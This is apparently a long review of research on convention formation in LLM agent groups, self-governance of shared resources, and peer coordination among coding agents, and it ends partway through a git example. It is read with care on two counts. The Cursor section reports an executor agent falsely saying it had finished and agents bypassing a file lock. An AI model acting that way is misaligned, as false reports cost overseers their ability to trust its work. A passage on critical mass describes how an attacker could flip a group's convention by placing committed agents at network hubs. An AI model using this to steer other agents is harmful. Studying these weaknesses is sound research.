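Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that nobody can distinguish this behaviour from models reproducing experiments in their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out that different models favour different letters, which is hard to explain if they are repeating a memorised result. The objection matters for using such groups to study how societies work, but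 it matters less for whether agents can coordinate, because an agent can't predict which letter its group will choose from how the experiment usually ends.

A more practical worry is that agents may start with the same preferences. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with open-weight models, again in groups of 24 with ten names. At first, every agent saw the names in the same order, and groups seemed to agree mainly because their members already favoured the same names. When each agent saw the names in its own order, groups running seven of the eight models still agreed but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and groups running the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Most of the models can therefore form a convention through play even without a shared order.

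### How unbiased agents form a biased group

Ashery and colleagues found that some of the ten letters won far more often than others. If the letters were interchangeable, each would win about a tenth of the runs. Researchers use the term collective bias for a group's tendency to settle on one of several equivalent options more often than its members' initial preferences would predict. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents settled on some letters more often than others, even though neither model had a detectable preference among the ten on its first choice.

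To find the source of the bias, the researchers reduced the game to two letters, Q and M. With no games to remember, Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 tries, which is consistent with no preference. After one game, it nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, and still showed no overall preference.

The bias appeared in the third game. Each row of the table compares two histories, identical except that Q and M are swapped. The figures show how often the agent picked the letter its latest partner had used.

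| The agent's first two games | Latest partner used M | Latest partner used Q |
|---|---|---|
| Two mismatches | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| A match, then a mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| A mismatch, then a match | 100% | 99.6% |
| Two matches | 99.9% | 98.9% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same figure in both columns. Llama 3.1 followed its partner to M more readily than to Q in every row, and the gap was widest after two mismatches. If all eight histories are equally common, agents pick M in 56.3% of third games. Their partners then see M and match on it more often, which pushes the next choices further towards M.

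Ashery and colleagues conclude that it isn't easy to deduce collective bias from isolated agents. That is true if the test only looks at first choices. But a developer can produce a table like this one by showing a single agent made-up histories, so it should be possible to find the bias without running a group.

### Why large groups become predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, did this for every possible history. Each game between two words has four possible pairs of choices. An agent that remembers up to five games can therefore be in

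1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365

different memory states. For each state, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would choose each word. They then simulated agents that looked up these probabilities instead of querying the model. Results from such extracted policies agreed closely with those from directly queried agents, and the method made it possible to simulate groups of 10,000 or more.

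The study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words that tend to reveal social bias. Interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had. It also created a preference for "African" over "White" among agents that had started out neutral. It could even reverse a preference. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", while Phi-4 and QwQ groups settled on "her", though the four models' first choices had been nearly identical.

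The favoured word won more often as groups grew. For GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the figures were:

| Agents in the group | Runs won by "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

One or two chance matches can determine which word a group of three adopts, but in a group of 1,000 these accidents largely cancel out and the agents' slight lean toward one word determines the result. Above a certain group size, the same word always won. That size ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

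Flint and colleagues described the limit of a very large group, where luck plays no part, with what physicists call a mean-field equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j).

Here xₖ is the share of agents in memory state k. Playing a game updates an agent's memory, so the first term counts agents leaving state k and the sum counts agents entering it. An agent in state i meets one in state j with probability xᵢxⱼ, and then moves to state k with probability Pₖ(i, j).

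A much simpler agent shows how the equation works. Suppose it remembers only the last word it heard. If that was M, it always says M, and if it was Q, it says Q 90% of the time and M 10% of the time. Let x be the share of agents that last heard M. A random partner says M with probability x + 0.1(1 − x), so

dx/dt = −x + x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1(1 − x).

This is positive until x reaches 1, so M takes over from any starting point. Everyone saying Q would also be a fixed point if no agent ever deviated, but these agents do, so agreement on Q can't last.

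A consensus is stable if small disturbances die out. For most combinations of model and word pair, either both consensuses were stable or only the one on the favoured word was. When both are stable, a large group still reaches the same one every time, because its agents always start with empty memories and the group follows the same path.

A few groups never settled on a convention. When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", both consensus states were unstable, so large groups that came close to agreement drifted away from it and remained mixed. Large Llama groups also failed to agree when the options were "old" and "young". Identical agents that are rewarded for matching therefore don't always develop a convention, even with only two options.

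### Does a foregone conclusion count as a convention?

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that an outcome every run reaches is not a norm. Under its definition, group members must be able to affect something the others act as if they care about, such as their points. Separate groups in similar conditions must also be able to end up with different regularities. The game with ten letters passes because the winning letter varied, though the paper calls this a weak pass because of the collective bias. Flint and colleagues' larger groups fail because the same word always won.

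Anagnou and Salge call such an outcome "social scaffolding", meaning that the agents influence each other but the structure of their interaction fixes the result. They compare it to trading firms that compete to react faster than their rivals. The firms influence each other, but the competition can only make them faster.

Lewis would probably have disagreed with Anagnou and Salge about some of these groups. His definition requires an alternative that everyone would prefer to follow if the others did, however rarely groups reach it. Anagnou and Salge explicitly rule out alternatives that groups never reach from similar starting conditions. When both consensus states are stable, a group that began with the less favoured word would keep it, which is enough for Lewis. When the alternative is unstable, even Lewis's definition is hard to meet, because the agents would abandon the alternative.

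The disagreement is partly about words, but the underlying difference has practical consequences. Two large groups of GPT-4o agents that had never met would both arrive at "his", so they could merge without trouble, much as strangers can meet at a focal point. If chance had decided each group's convention, they would clash half the time. A large GPT-4o group and a large Phi-4 group, however, would almost certainly clash.

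### When agents can see the whole group

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) found in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* that larger groups were worse at agreeing. Each agent started with one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" and "z". One agent at a time received a list of all the others' current opinions under random names, and had to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, and the prompt contained no reward or instruction to agree. The researchers queried ten models directly.

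Most of the models tended to follow the majority. If m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, the chance that an agent chose the first was approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The majority force, β, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At β = 0, the model picks either option with equal probability. At β = 2, an agent in a group split 60 to 40 joins the majority 69% of the time.

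The formula also shows why agreement is harder to maintain in larger groups. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent chooses differently with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is 1.8% at β = 2. At that rate, a group of 50 has about one dissenter at any time, and a group of 1,000 has about 18. In a group of N agents, the expected number of dissenters, Ne^(−2β), falls below one only if β is greater than ½ ln N. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the group's random fluctuations. For most models, β also fell as the list grew longer.

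They estimated that the largest group that could agree in a reasonable time was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size they tried. The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is rough because they timed only one run at that size.

At first sight, this contradicts Flint and colleagues, whose groups became more predictable as they grew. But the designs differ in several ways.

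| | Games in pairs (Flint) | Whole group in view (De Marzo) |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | its own last five games | everyone's current opinion |
| Reward for matching | yes | no |
| Preference for one option | left in place | cancelled by swapping the names at random |
| What counts as agreement | 98% of recent games match | everyone has the same opinion |

An agent that remembers five games has the same amount to read in a group of 20 or 20,000, while a list of everyone's opinions grows with the group. The swapping also removed the lean that decides the outcome in Flint and colleagues' large groups. Finally, unanimity is a strict standard. With β = 1.5, a large group would never reach it in practice, but about 93% of its members would still share an opinion, which may be good enough for many purposes.

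De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of working together, not an ability to carry out complex tasks. According to the article, coding agents might keep copying an inefficient function just because it is already common in their code.

### Memory and neighbours

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, returned to games in pairs but let each agent meet only three neighbours. They queried Gemini 2.0 Flash directly in groups of 16, with ten letters and the same payoffs as before. They varied the network and the number of games agents remembered across 432 runs. Each run lasted 1,600 games, or about 200 per agent. The table shows how often pairs matched at the end.

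| Games remembered | Networks with short paths | Networks with tighter clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Longer memories made agreement harder, probably because the prompt still included old games after the neighbours had switched letters. They also left more letters in use at the end. In clustered networks, pairs matched about 90% of the time while the group still used several letters, as the theory of local clusters predicts. Agents that linked different clusters had the lowest success rates.

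A group can stop changing without reaching agreement. When agents had a memory of ten games, clustered networks settled after about 190 games and the other networks after about 615, but the clustered networks still had more letters in use.

A rule of replying to partners' recent choices fitted the agents' behaviour better than a rule of repeating whatever had earned the most. This makes them more like the agents in Young's model than those in Shoham and Tennenholtz's. Claude Haiku 4.5, shown a sample of 240 histories, chose the same letter as Gemini 95.4% of the time. The findings may therefore apply to other models, although this check covered only single choices.

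Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied much larger networks (1,000 to 100,000 agents) using the policies that Flint and colleagues had extracted. With three of the four models, groups usually took longer to agree when each agent had four neighbours. The slowest QwQ group took twelve times as long as a fully mixed group. With 16 neighbours, no QwQ group took more than 1.8 times as long.

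Nearly all of these groups eventually agreed, including those in which each agent had four neighbours, though the agents had only two words to choose from and a run could last 100,000 rounds.

The network occasionally changed the result. GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he" in fully mixed groups of 5,000 or more, but always on "he" when there were 100,000 agents with four neighbours each. Llama groups never agreed on either "old" or "young" in large mixed groups, but they could when each agent had fixed neighbours. When the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every game, the groups again failed to agree, so the agents evidently needed to keep meeting the same partners.

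### How many agents can overturn a convention

In the naming game and in the human experiment where a quarter of the group was enough to change the convention, the old and new names were equally good, and the critical mass was a single number. Ashery and colleagues found that for language models, the critical mass also depends on which option the group already uses. They let a group settle on one of two letters, then added agents that always used the other.

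The critical mass ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned their less favoured letter without any committed agents. The comparison between models is imperfect because the Llama 3 agents remembered three games and the others five. Most groups also had only 30 rounds to switch, so the experiment would have missed slower takeovers.

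Passaro and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 simulated agents. The table shows the median critical mass across word pairs when they placed the committed agents at random. It leaves out cases where the group abandoned its word on its own.

| Model | Favoured word in place, fully mixed | Favoured word, four neighbours | Other word in place, fully mixed | Other word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
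| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 31% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% |
| QwQ-32B | 44% | 42% | 23% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 29% | 13% | 26% | 10% |

A developer who tested only a fully mixed group of Phi-4 agents would overestimate by more than half how many committed agents a sparse network can withstand. The position of the committed agents matters even more. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when committed agents were at the hubs, 16% when they were placed randomly and 35% when they were at the least connected points. An attacker could therefore change a group's convention by placing a few committed agents where they will meet many others, without breaking into any existing agent.

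With more than two options, a group may also move from one convention to another through a third. Passaro and colleagues note that this changes how difficult an attack is. They cite *Indirect tipping* (2026), which studies critical mass in groups of open-weight models such as Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B.

These figures are a poor guide to current systems. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the critical mass varied so much among them that the results give little basis for predicting it in newer models.

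### Groups that mix models

Each group described so far consisted of copies of one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put different models in the same group, and included newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5. They queried the models directly. Each group had 24 agents, usually eight from each of three models in the same family. In each game, one agent said a meaningless five-letter label and another added it to its memory, which held 20 labels. At the start, each agent's memory was filled with its own model's label. The prompt offered no reward and didn't mention agreement as a goal.

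In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often. In groups of two models, the larger one's label won 81% of runs for Claude and 67% for GPT-5, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, too close to chance to identify a leader.

Their explanation is that larger models exaggerate the majority in their memory. If 12 of the 20 labels in its memory are the same, such a model outputs that label more than 60% of the time. It therefore keeps repeating its own label, while weaker models switch more readily. The effect resembles that of a committed minority, except that nobody told these agents to stick to one label, and even the strongest models' agents moved partway towards the others' labels before the group settled.

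So agents with equal standing can still have unequal influence. If a developer puts one strong model among several cheaper ones, the group's habits may come mostly from the strong one, even if it has no information that the others lack. In groups of only Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that started with empty memories, each of the three labels became the convention in some runs. Collective bias may therefore be weaker with meaningless labels, though Minegishi and colleagues didn't test groups large enough to find out whether the same label would eventually become the convention every time.

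*KoAGE* (2026) describes a freer task, in which communities of four different models coined Korean names. They produced a shared name in 31 of 32 sessions, though a session counted even if only two agents gave the same name. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposed 25 of the 31 names. The mixed communities did about as well as their strongest member did alone.

### Groups that mix people and agents

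Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds. The software paired members at random without telling them whether their partner was a person or an AI agent running Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Each member wrote a description, then saw their partner's and a score for how similar the two were. The researchers measured agreement by the average similarity in meaning between members' final descriptions.

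| Agents among the 24 members | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 0.73 |

When a group included three agents, they adapted to the people and agreement rose slightly. With eight or twelve agents, agreement fell because the agents started with similar descriptions of the shape and mostly kept to them, while the people had their own ways of seeing it. With 18 agents, the people moved towards the agents' descriptions.

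Groups of three agents and groups of 18 agreed about equally well, but on different kinds of description, which similarity scores alone would not have shown. Members used words such as "rabbit" and "sit" in groups of three, but listed triangles and squares in groups of 18, where the people also reported less agreement with the group's final description.

A smaller version of the model disrupted the group far less. Agreement was 0.73 with eight agents running the smaller model, compared with 0.53 with eight running the larger one, apparently because the weaker agents' descriptions changed too much from round to round to influence people in any one direction. The share of agents needed to disrupt a group probably depends on the model.

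The numbers of people and agents in the statistical tests are also consistent with a single group at each share. Chance events early on can decide what a group of 24 settles on, so the dip in the middle could partly reflect the particular groups tested. Chen and colleagues would need several groups at each share to rule that out.

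## Field studies of groups that govern themselves

Members of Chen and colleagues' groups could not propose a rule for describing the shape or object when a partner ignored one. People who share a fishing ground or an irrigation canal can do both, and some have kept their rules for centuries.

Farmers who share an irrigation canal have a harder problem than a group agreeing on a name for a face. Once everyone in the group uses the same name, no member gains by using another. But a farmer can gain by taking water out of turn even if every other farmer waits, and if enough farmers do it, the last fields on the canal stay dry. Groups that solve this problem tend to make their rules deliberately, watch for violations and punish them.

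### Many centres instead of one

Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) used the word "polycentric" for American metropolitan areas, where cities, counties and special districts govern side by side and none has authority over the whole. They argued that many formally independent centres of decision can work as a system to the extent that they take one another into account, whether by competing, signing contracts or taking their disputes to someone who can settle them. They were replying to reformers who complained of "too many governments and not enough government" and wanted to merge them.

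Their main example of polycentric governance was water in southern California. The City of Los Angeles built the first big aqueduct and made neighbouring places join the city if they wanted its water. This caused so much resentment that later projects needed everyone's consent. A coalition of cities negotiated through the League of California Cities and formed a new district to bring in water from the Colorado River. Cities that pumped from the same underground basin took disputes over their shares to the state courts. Polycentric governance can therefore include arbiters, as long as no single one decides everything.

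The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied American police departments in the 1970s and found no case in which a large central department outperformed smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. But areas did better when only a few organisations ran the crime laboratories and radio systems, so the best number of organisations depended on the job.

### A lottery for fishing sites

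Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, describes a fishery at Alanya, on the south coast of Turkey, that Fikret Berkes had studied. About 100 fishers worked there. In the early 1970s they fought over the best places to set their nets, sometimes violently, and the competition raised everyone's costs. Members of the local cooperative began to experiment with ways of sharing out the sites. After more than ten years of trial and error, the fishers had these rules:

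1. Each September, they list everyone with a fishing licence, including people outside the cooperative. They also list the named sites, which are far enough apart that nets at one don't block the fish from the next.
2. They draw lots for their starting sites.
3. From September to January, each fisher moves one site east every day. From January to May, each moves one site west every day, because the fish have reversed their migration.

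SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file last updated in 2025, adds that a master fisherman compiles the lists. If there are more boats than sites, some fishers draw blanks and join the rotation later. With four boats, three sites and one blank, the first four days might look like this:

| Day | West site | Middle site | East site | Rests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | A | B | C |
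| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | B | C | D | A |

In 1985 there were 40 boats and 37 sites. If the blanks rotated as in the table, then in every 40 days each boat fished each site once and rested for three days.

Choosing fishing sites is a role-splitting game, and the fishers solved it with just one random draw a year. Kaivanto (2018) models such lotteries as correlated equilibria, like the coin flip used to decide when each of two radios transmits, and finds that they are fair and raise the fishery's total expected value.

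The rotation also makes cheating easy to notice. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early, so an intruder meets the person with the most reason to object. The other fishers support that person because they want the same protection when they have a good site. According to Ostrom, the fishers dealt with the few breaches at the local coffeehouse. The case file records social sanctions and sometimes threats of violence.

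The state played only a small role. A national law gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and the fishers left a copy of their agreement with the mayor and the local police each year. The agreement was not legally binding, and the case file reports that no later data on the fishery were found. Alanya is therefore good evidence that users can end a conflict by making their own rule, but not that the rule lasts.

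### Who watches, who fines and who judges

The irrigation canals around Valencia, Spain, have a much longer record of self-government. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules, some of which were already old. When water is scarce, as it usually is, it passes from farm to farm in a fixed order, and each farmer takes as much as the crops need without wasting any. The next farmer waits beside the canal and can easily watch the one taking water. Farmers also watch the paid guards who patrol the canals.

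Economists had expected nobody to monitor, because the person who catches a thief bears the trouble while everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom argued that monitors also benefit by learning whether others follow the rules. Most farmers are willing to obey as long as most others do, and they can find out only by looking. Guards in these systems also had a more direct incentive, because they kept part of the fines.

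Castellón had similar rules, and its books of fines survive for 1443 and 1486. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, of which roughly 200 a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, so there was less than one recorded theft for every 100 chances. Guards must have missed some thefts, but even if there were four times as many, farmers chose not to steal about 97% of the time.

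Yet the fines were tiny, "a few pennies at the most", although the rules allowed much larger ones. A thief who is caught with probability q and then pays a fine f loses qf on average, which can't have outweighed the benefit of saving a threatened crop. Ostrom thought that offenders cared more about humiliation and their reputation for reliability. Offenders who were caught also learned that other thieves would probably be caught, so it was safe to go back to obeying the rules. A heavy fine on a usually honest farmer in trouble might only have caused resentment.

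Penalties like these are called graduated sanctions because they start small and grow for serious or repeated offences, up to banishment. How much a group can forgive depends on the damage an offence does. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka, during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone took more wood from the common forest than the rules allowed. Inspectors kept quiet because they believed the hardship was temporary. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, a single broken dike could do great harm during a drought, so all the men patrolled the dikes together every night.

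Valencia's farmers take disputes to a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. Its members are the elected heads of seven canals, each of whom must farm land on his own canal. They question the parties without lawyers, decide at once, and apply the rules of the canal concerned. The head of that canal does not take part in the decision.

In nearby Murcia, organisers draw the names of five canal heads and two inspectors each month to form the court. The mayor presides and votes only to break a tie. In a severe drought, Valencia's canal heads have even more discretion and decide how long each farmer may have water.

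These people are arbiters, since they decide when their neighbours can't. But on most days the fixed order determines who irrigates next, so they have little to do with ordinary sharing. Each canal head also answers to the farmers, who hold elections every two or three years. Instead of a central arbiter, these groups had several local ones who made decisions quickly and cheaply.

### Eight principles and 77 cases

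Ostrom drew eight design principles from groups that had lasted. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies and coded 77 cases from them. They split three of the principles in two. The table gives the share of successful and failed cases in which each condition was present. The totals differ because many case reports didn't cover every condition.

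| Condition | Successful cases | Failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
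| 4a. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Sanctions are graduated | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Governments respect users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Larger systems have several nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

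Every condition was more common among successful groups than failed ones. The difference was largest for monitors who answer to the users, though only nine failed cases reported on this. More than a third of the failed groups had monitors of some kind, so it seems to matter whom the monitors work for. Almost every successful group had a cheap way to resolve conflicts, but so did more than half of the failed ones. A local court may be close to necessary, but it isn't enough if a group's other rules are bad.

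The counts can't show what caused what. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 forests in India in which guarded forests were in worse condition, because villagers tended to hire guards after a forest had deteriorated. Other critics doubt particular principles. Herders in the Sahel negotiate access to overlapping pastures, so strict boundaries would hinder them. In a district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend time reaching consensus rather than impose penalties.

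A more general worry is how the cases were selected. Ostrom began with groups that had survived, and wrote that they showed that robust self-government was feasible but "obviously not" that it was likely. She wasn't yet willing to call her principles necessary. The review does better because it includes failures, but researchers may be more likely to write about striking successes and failures than ordinary ones. *Reflecting on the next generation of models for community-based natural resources management*, a 2010 journal editorial, notes that there are many successes but seemingly as many failures.

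Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the researchers create the groups. In experiments that Ostrom later ran with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker, eight people could put tokens into a shared resource that paid less per token as it became crowded. The group would have earned the most by putting in 36 tokens in total. Game theory predicted 64, and groups that couldn't talk put in even more. Groups did much better when they could talk face to face, although nobody enforced their promises. When people could fine each other but not talk, they used the resource better but wasted much of the gain on fines. Groups that talked and chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning about 90% of the maximum after subtracting the cost of the fines.

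Valencia and Murcia are partial counterexamples to another objection from critics, that such methods suit only small groups. Murcia's more than 13,000 farms belong to about 30 irrigation communities, whose heads meet in a general assembly. However, this kind of nesting has the weakest support in the table, and farmers still do most of their monitoring among neighbours on the same canal.

Vincent Ostrom and colleagues noted in 1961 that having more centres of decision-making can also create more ways to avoid a decision. If cleaning up pollution is costly, each town can excuse its inaction by pointing to the others. If the towns avoid going to a higher authority, any one of them can veto a plan, and officials tend to keep quiet about their differences to protect the agreement. The towns can break the deadlock by appealing to the state, but they then lose some control over their own affairs.

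### Language models with a lake to share

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) turned the fishing problem into GovSim, a test for language models. Five agents running the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see everyone's catch and can talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A run lasts up to 12 months.

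If the lake holds h tons and the agents catch x, the stock doesn't shrink as long as 2(h − x) ≥ h, so they can safely take half. From a full lake, that is 10 tons each. A small excess is enough to ruin them:

| Month | Stock | Catch if each wants 11 tons | Left to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | 70 | 55 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 39 tons, instead of the 120 it would have caught by taking 10 every month.

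The researchers ran each model 15 times, five times each with the lake, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o kept the resource going for the full year in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other eight models in the main comparison never did.

These models are now out of date, and many of their failures seem to come from poor foresight more than from poor governance. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch on their own, none chose a sustainable one more than 30% of the time. Models that were better at calculating the safe catch also made their resources last longer. Adding a sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the safe amount extended survival by four months on average. But that sentence also included the safe amount, so the number may have helped the agents as much as the moral reasoning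 did.

Talking mattered here too, as the four best models overused the resource by 22% more without it. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the safe level. Excuses and punishment together made up only about 1% of what they said, and the agents had no way to fine anyone. Even so, when a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, some groups managed to restrain it. In one run, it took a large catch at first and smaller ones after the others had talked to it. Across all runs, though, adding the newcomer lowered the survival rate from 53% to 33%.

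GovSim left out two of the hardest parts of self-government. The software reported every catch accurately, so the agents didn't have to do any monitoring themselves. They could also make agreements but not binding rules. Later experiments have added sanctions, reputation and contracts, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) points out that the experimenters still chose or limited the institutions.

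In that study, agents discuss possible rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A software checker tests each proposal before the vote and returns faulty ones for revision. When fish were abundant, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points. When there was too little for everyone to survive, it gave no advantage. This is encouraging evidence for letting users make their own rules, but only where the resource can support everyone.

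*M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests of social behaviour, includes a task in which five agents vote on a minimum contribution to a common fund and on a penalty strength λ of 0, 1 or 2. They then contribute, and any agent can pay 1 to take λ away from another.

Even if agents vote for strong penalties, the penalties may not deter anyone. In the benchmark's basic contribution game, each of five agents has 10 tokens, and whatever they contribute is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. An agent that keeps all its tokens saves 10 but receives 3.2 less from the split, so it gains 6.8. Suppose the voting task paid the same way and each agent could punish another once per round. With λ = 2, each punishment would take away 2 tokens, so all four other agents would have to punish a free rider to outweigh its gain. With λ = 1, even four punishments would be too few. Each agent would also prefer to leave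 the cost of punishing to the others, a problem Valencia eased by paying its guards.

Other experiments change the agents' power or relationships. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool, whereas GovSim's agents all had equal rights. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns relationships to GovSim agents and varies which agents are connected.

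### What is hard to carry over to agents

A polycentric arrangement for AI agents would need several groups that make their own rules and a way to settle conflicts between them. For example, if agents from many companies shared a limited supply of computing time, those using one data centre could run a rota, a panel of them could hear complaints, and delegates from several data centres could decide what to do in a shortage. The rule-writing experiment tests only a small part of this design, because one assembly makes the rules for a single community and there is no second assembly to disagree or pass the blame.

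The human cases also depended on each participant having a single, lasting identity. Suppose an agent in GovSim takes 10 extra tons in the first month, and the others ban it for the remaining eleven. It gains 10 tons and loses the 110 it would have caught by staying within the limit. But if it can come back the next month under a new name, the ban has no effect. A lottery like Alanya's is also vulnerable, because a developer who runs 50 copies of an agent gets 50 tickets. Alanya's fishers needed licences to take part, and agents would need a similar credential tying each of them to a person or company.

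Reputation might work differently for agents than for people. One farmer's theft is little evidence about his neighbour, but if two agents run the same model with the same instructions, a breach by one is some evidence about the other. Other agents could therefore judge a model, or the company that runs it, by the conduct of many copies. This would give developers a reason to prevent breaches, but it could be unfair to a copy that someone else had tampered with.

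A sanction also has to affect something that the agent's choices depend on. Deducting points won't change the behavior of an agent that isn't trying to earn them. Cutting its computing budget may matter more to its principal, who can then change its instructions. Small first penalties are especially unlikely to work on agents without memory. The Castellón farmer who paid a few pennies remembered it at his next turn, but an agent that starts each session afresh won't learn from a warning unless someone includes the warning in its next prompt.

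## Reports from working systems with no manager agent

Coding agents that one company runs on the same project have no reason to cheat each other, so they don't need fines or courts, but they still have to divide the work. Two companies have published very different results from projects where their agents tried to divide the work as peers.

### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, wanted many agents to build a web browser together. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post by Lin, describes a first version in which all the agents had equal status and shared one file that listed what each was doing. An agent was supposed to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't claim the same task.

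The agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, some crashed while holding it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a longer follow-up, gives the figure as one to three agents and reports that more prompting didn't help.

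A single lock can slow a group this much even if no agent forgets to release it. Suppose an agent holds the lock for h minutes per task and works for another w minutes without it. Alone, it finishes a task every w + h minutes. A group can't finish more than one task every h minutes, because only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the group is at most (w + h)/h times as fast as one agent. If agents hold the lock for a third of the time a task takes, even a hundred agents can be at most three times as fast as one.

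Cursor then replaced the lock with a simpler rule. Any agent could read the file, but the system refused an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents now made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, in effect leaving them to one another.

Giving the agents different jobs solved most of these problems, though it took several attempts. In one version, a planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks, workers did them and a judge decided whether to continue. That system could move only as fast as its slowest worker. In the next version, the executor also did the planning, and it had so many duties that it stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and said it had finished when it hadn't. In the final version, planners divide the project and can pass parts of it to subplanners, while each worker completes one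 task on its own copy of the code.

Even this system leaves some decisions to peers. A planner sets the tasks but gets no information about which workers take them. Cursor also built an "integrator" agent to check and merge everyone's work, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to queue for it. The workers could resolve conflicts between their changes themselves.

### Sixteen agents and a folder of claims

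In February 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reported on an Anthropic project that had no manager agent at any stage. It reported that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that turns source code into processor instructions. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, and the 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

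Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and shared its changes through git. To claim a task, it wrote a text file named after the task in a folder called "current_tasks", and it deleted the file when it had finished. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to pick another. Given how git works, a collision would go like this:

1. Agents A and B both download the latest version of the project. Neither sees a claim on the code that handles "if" statements.
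2. Each creates a file called "parse_if_statement.txt" in its own copy of the folder.
3. Both try to upload their change. Git updates the shared version one upload at a time, and it accepts A's because A's arrives first.
4. Git refuses B's upload because the shared version now contains a change that B's copy lacks.
5. B downloads the new version, finds A's claim and picks another task.

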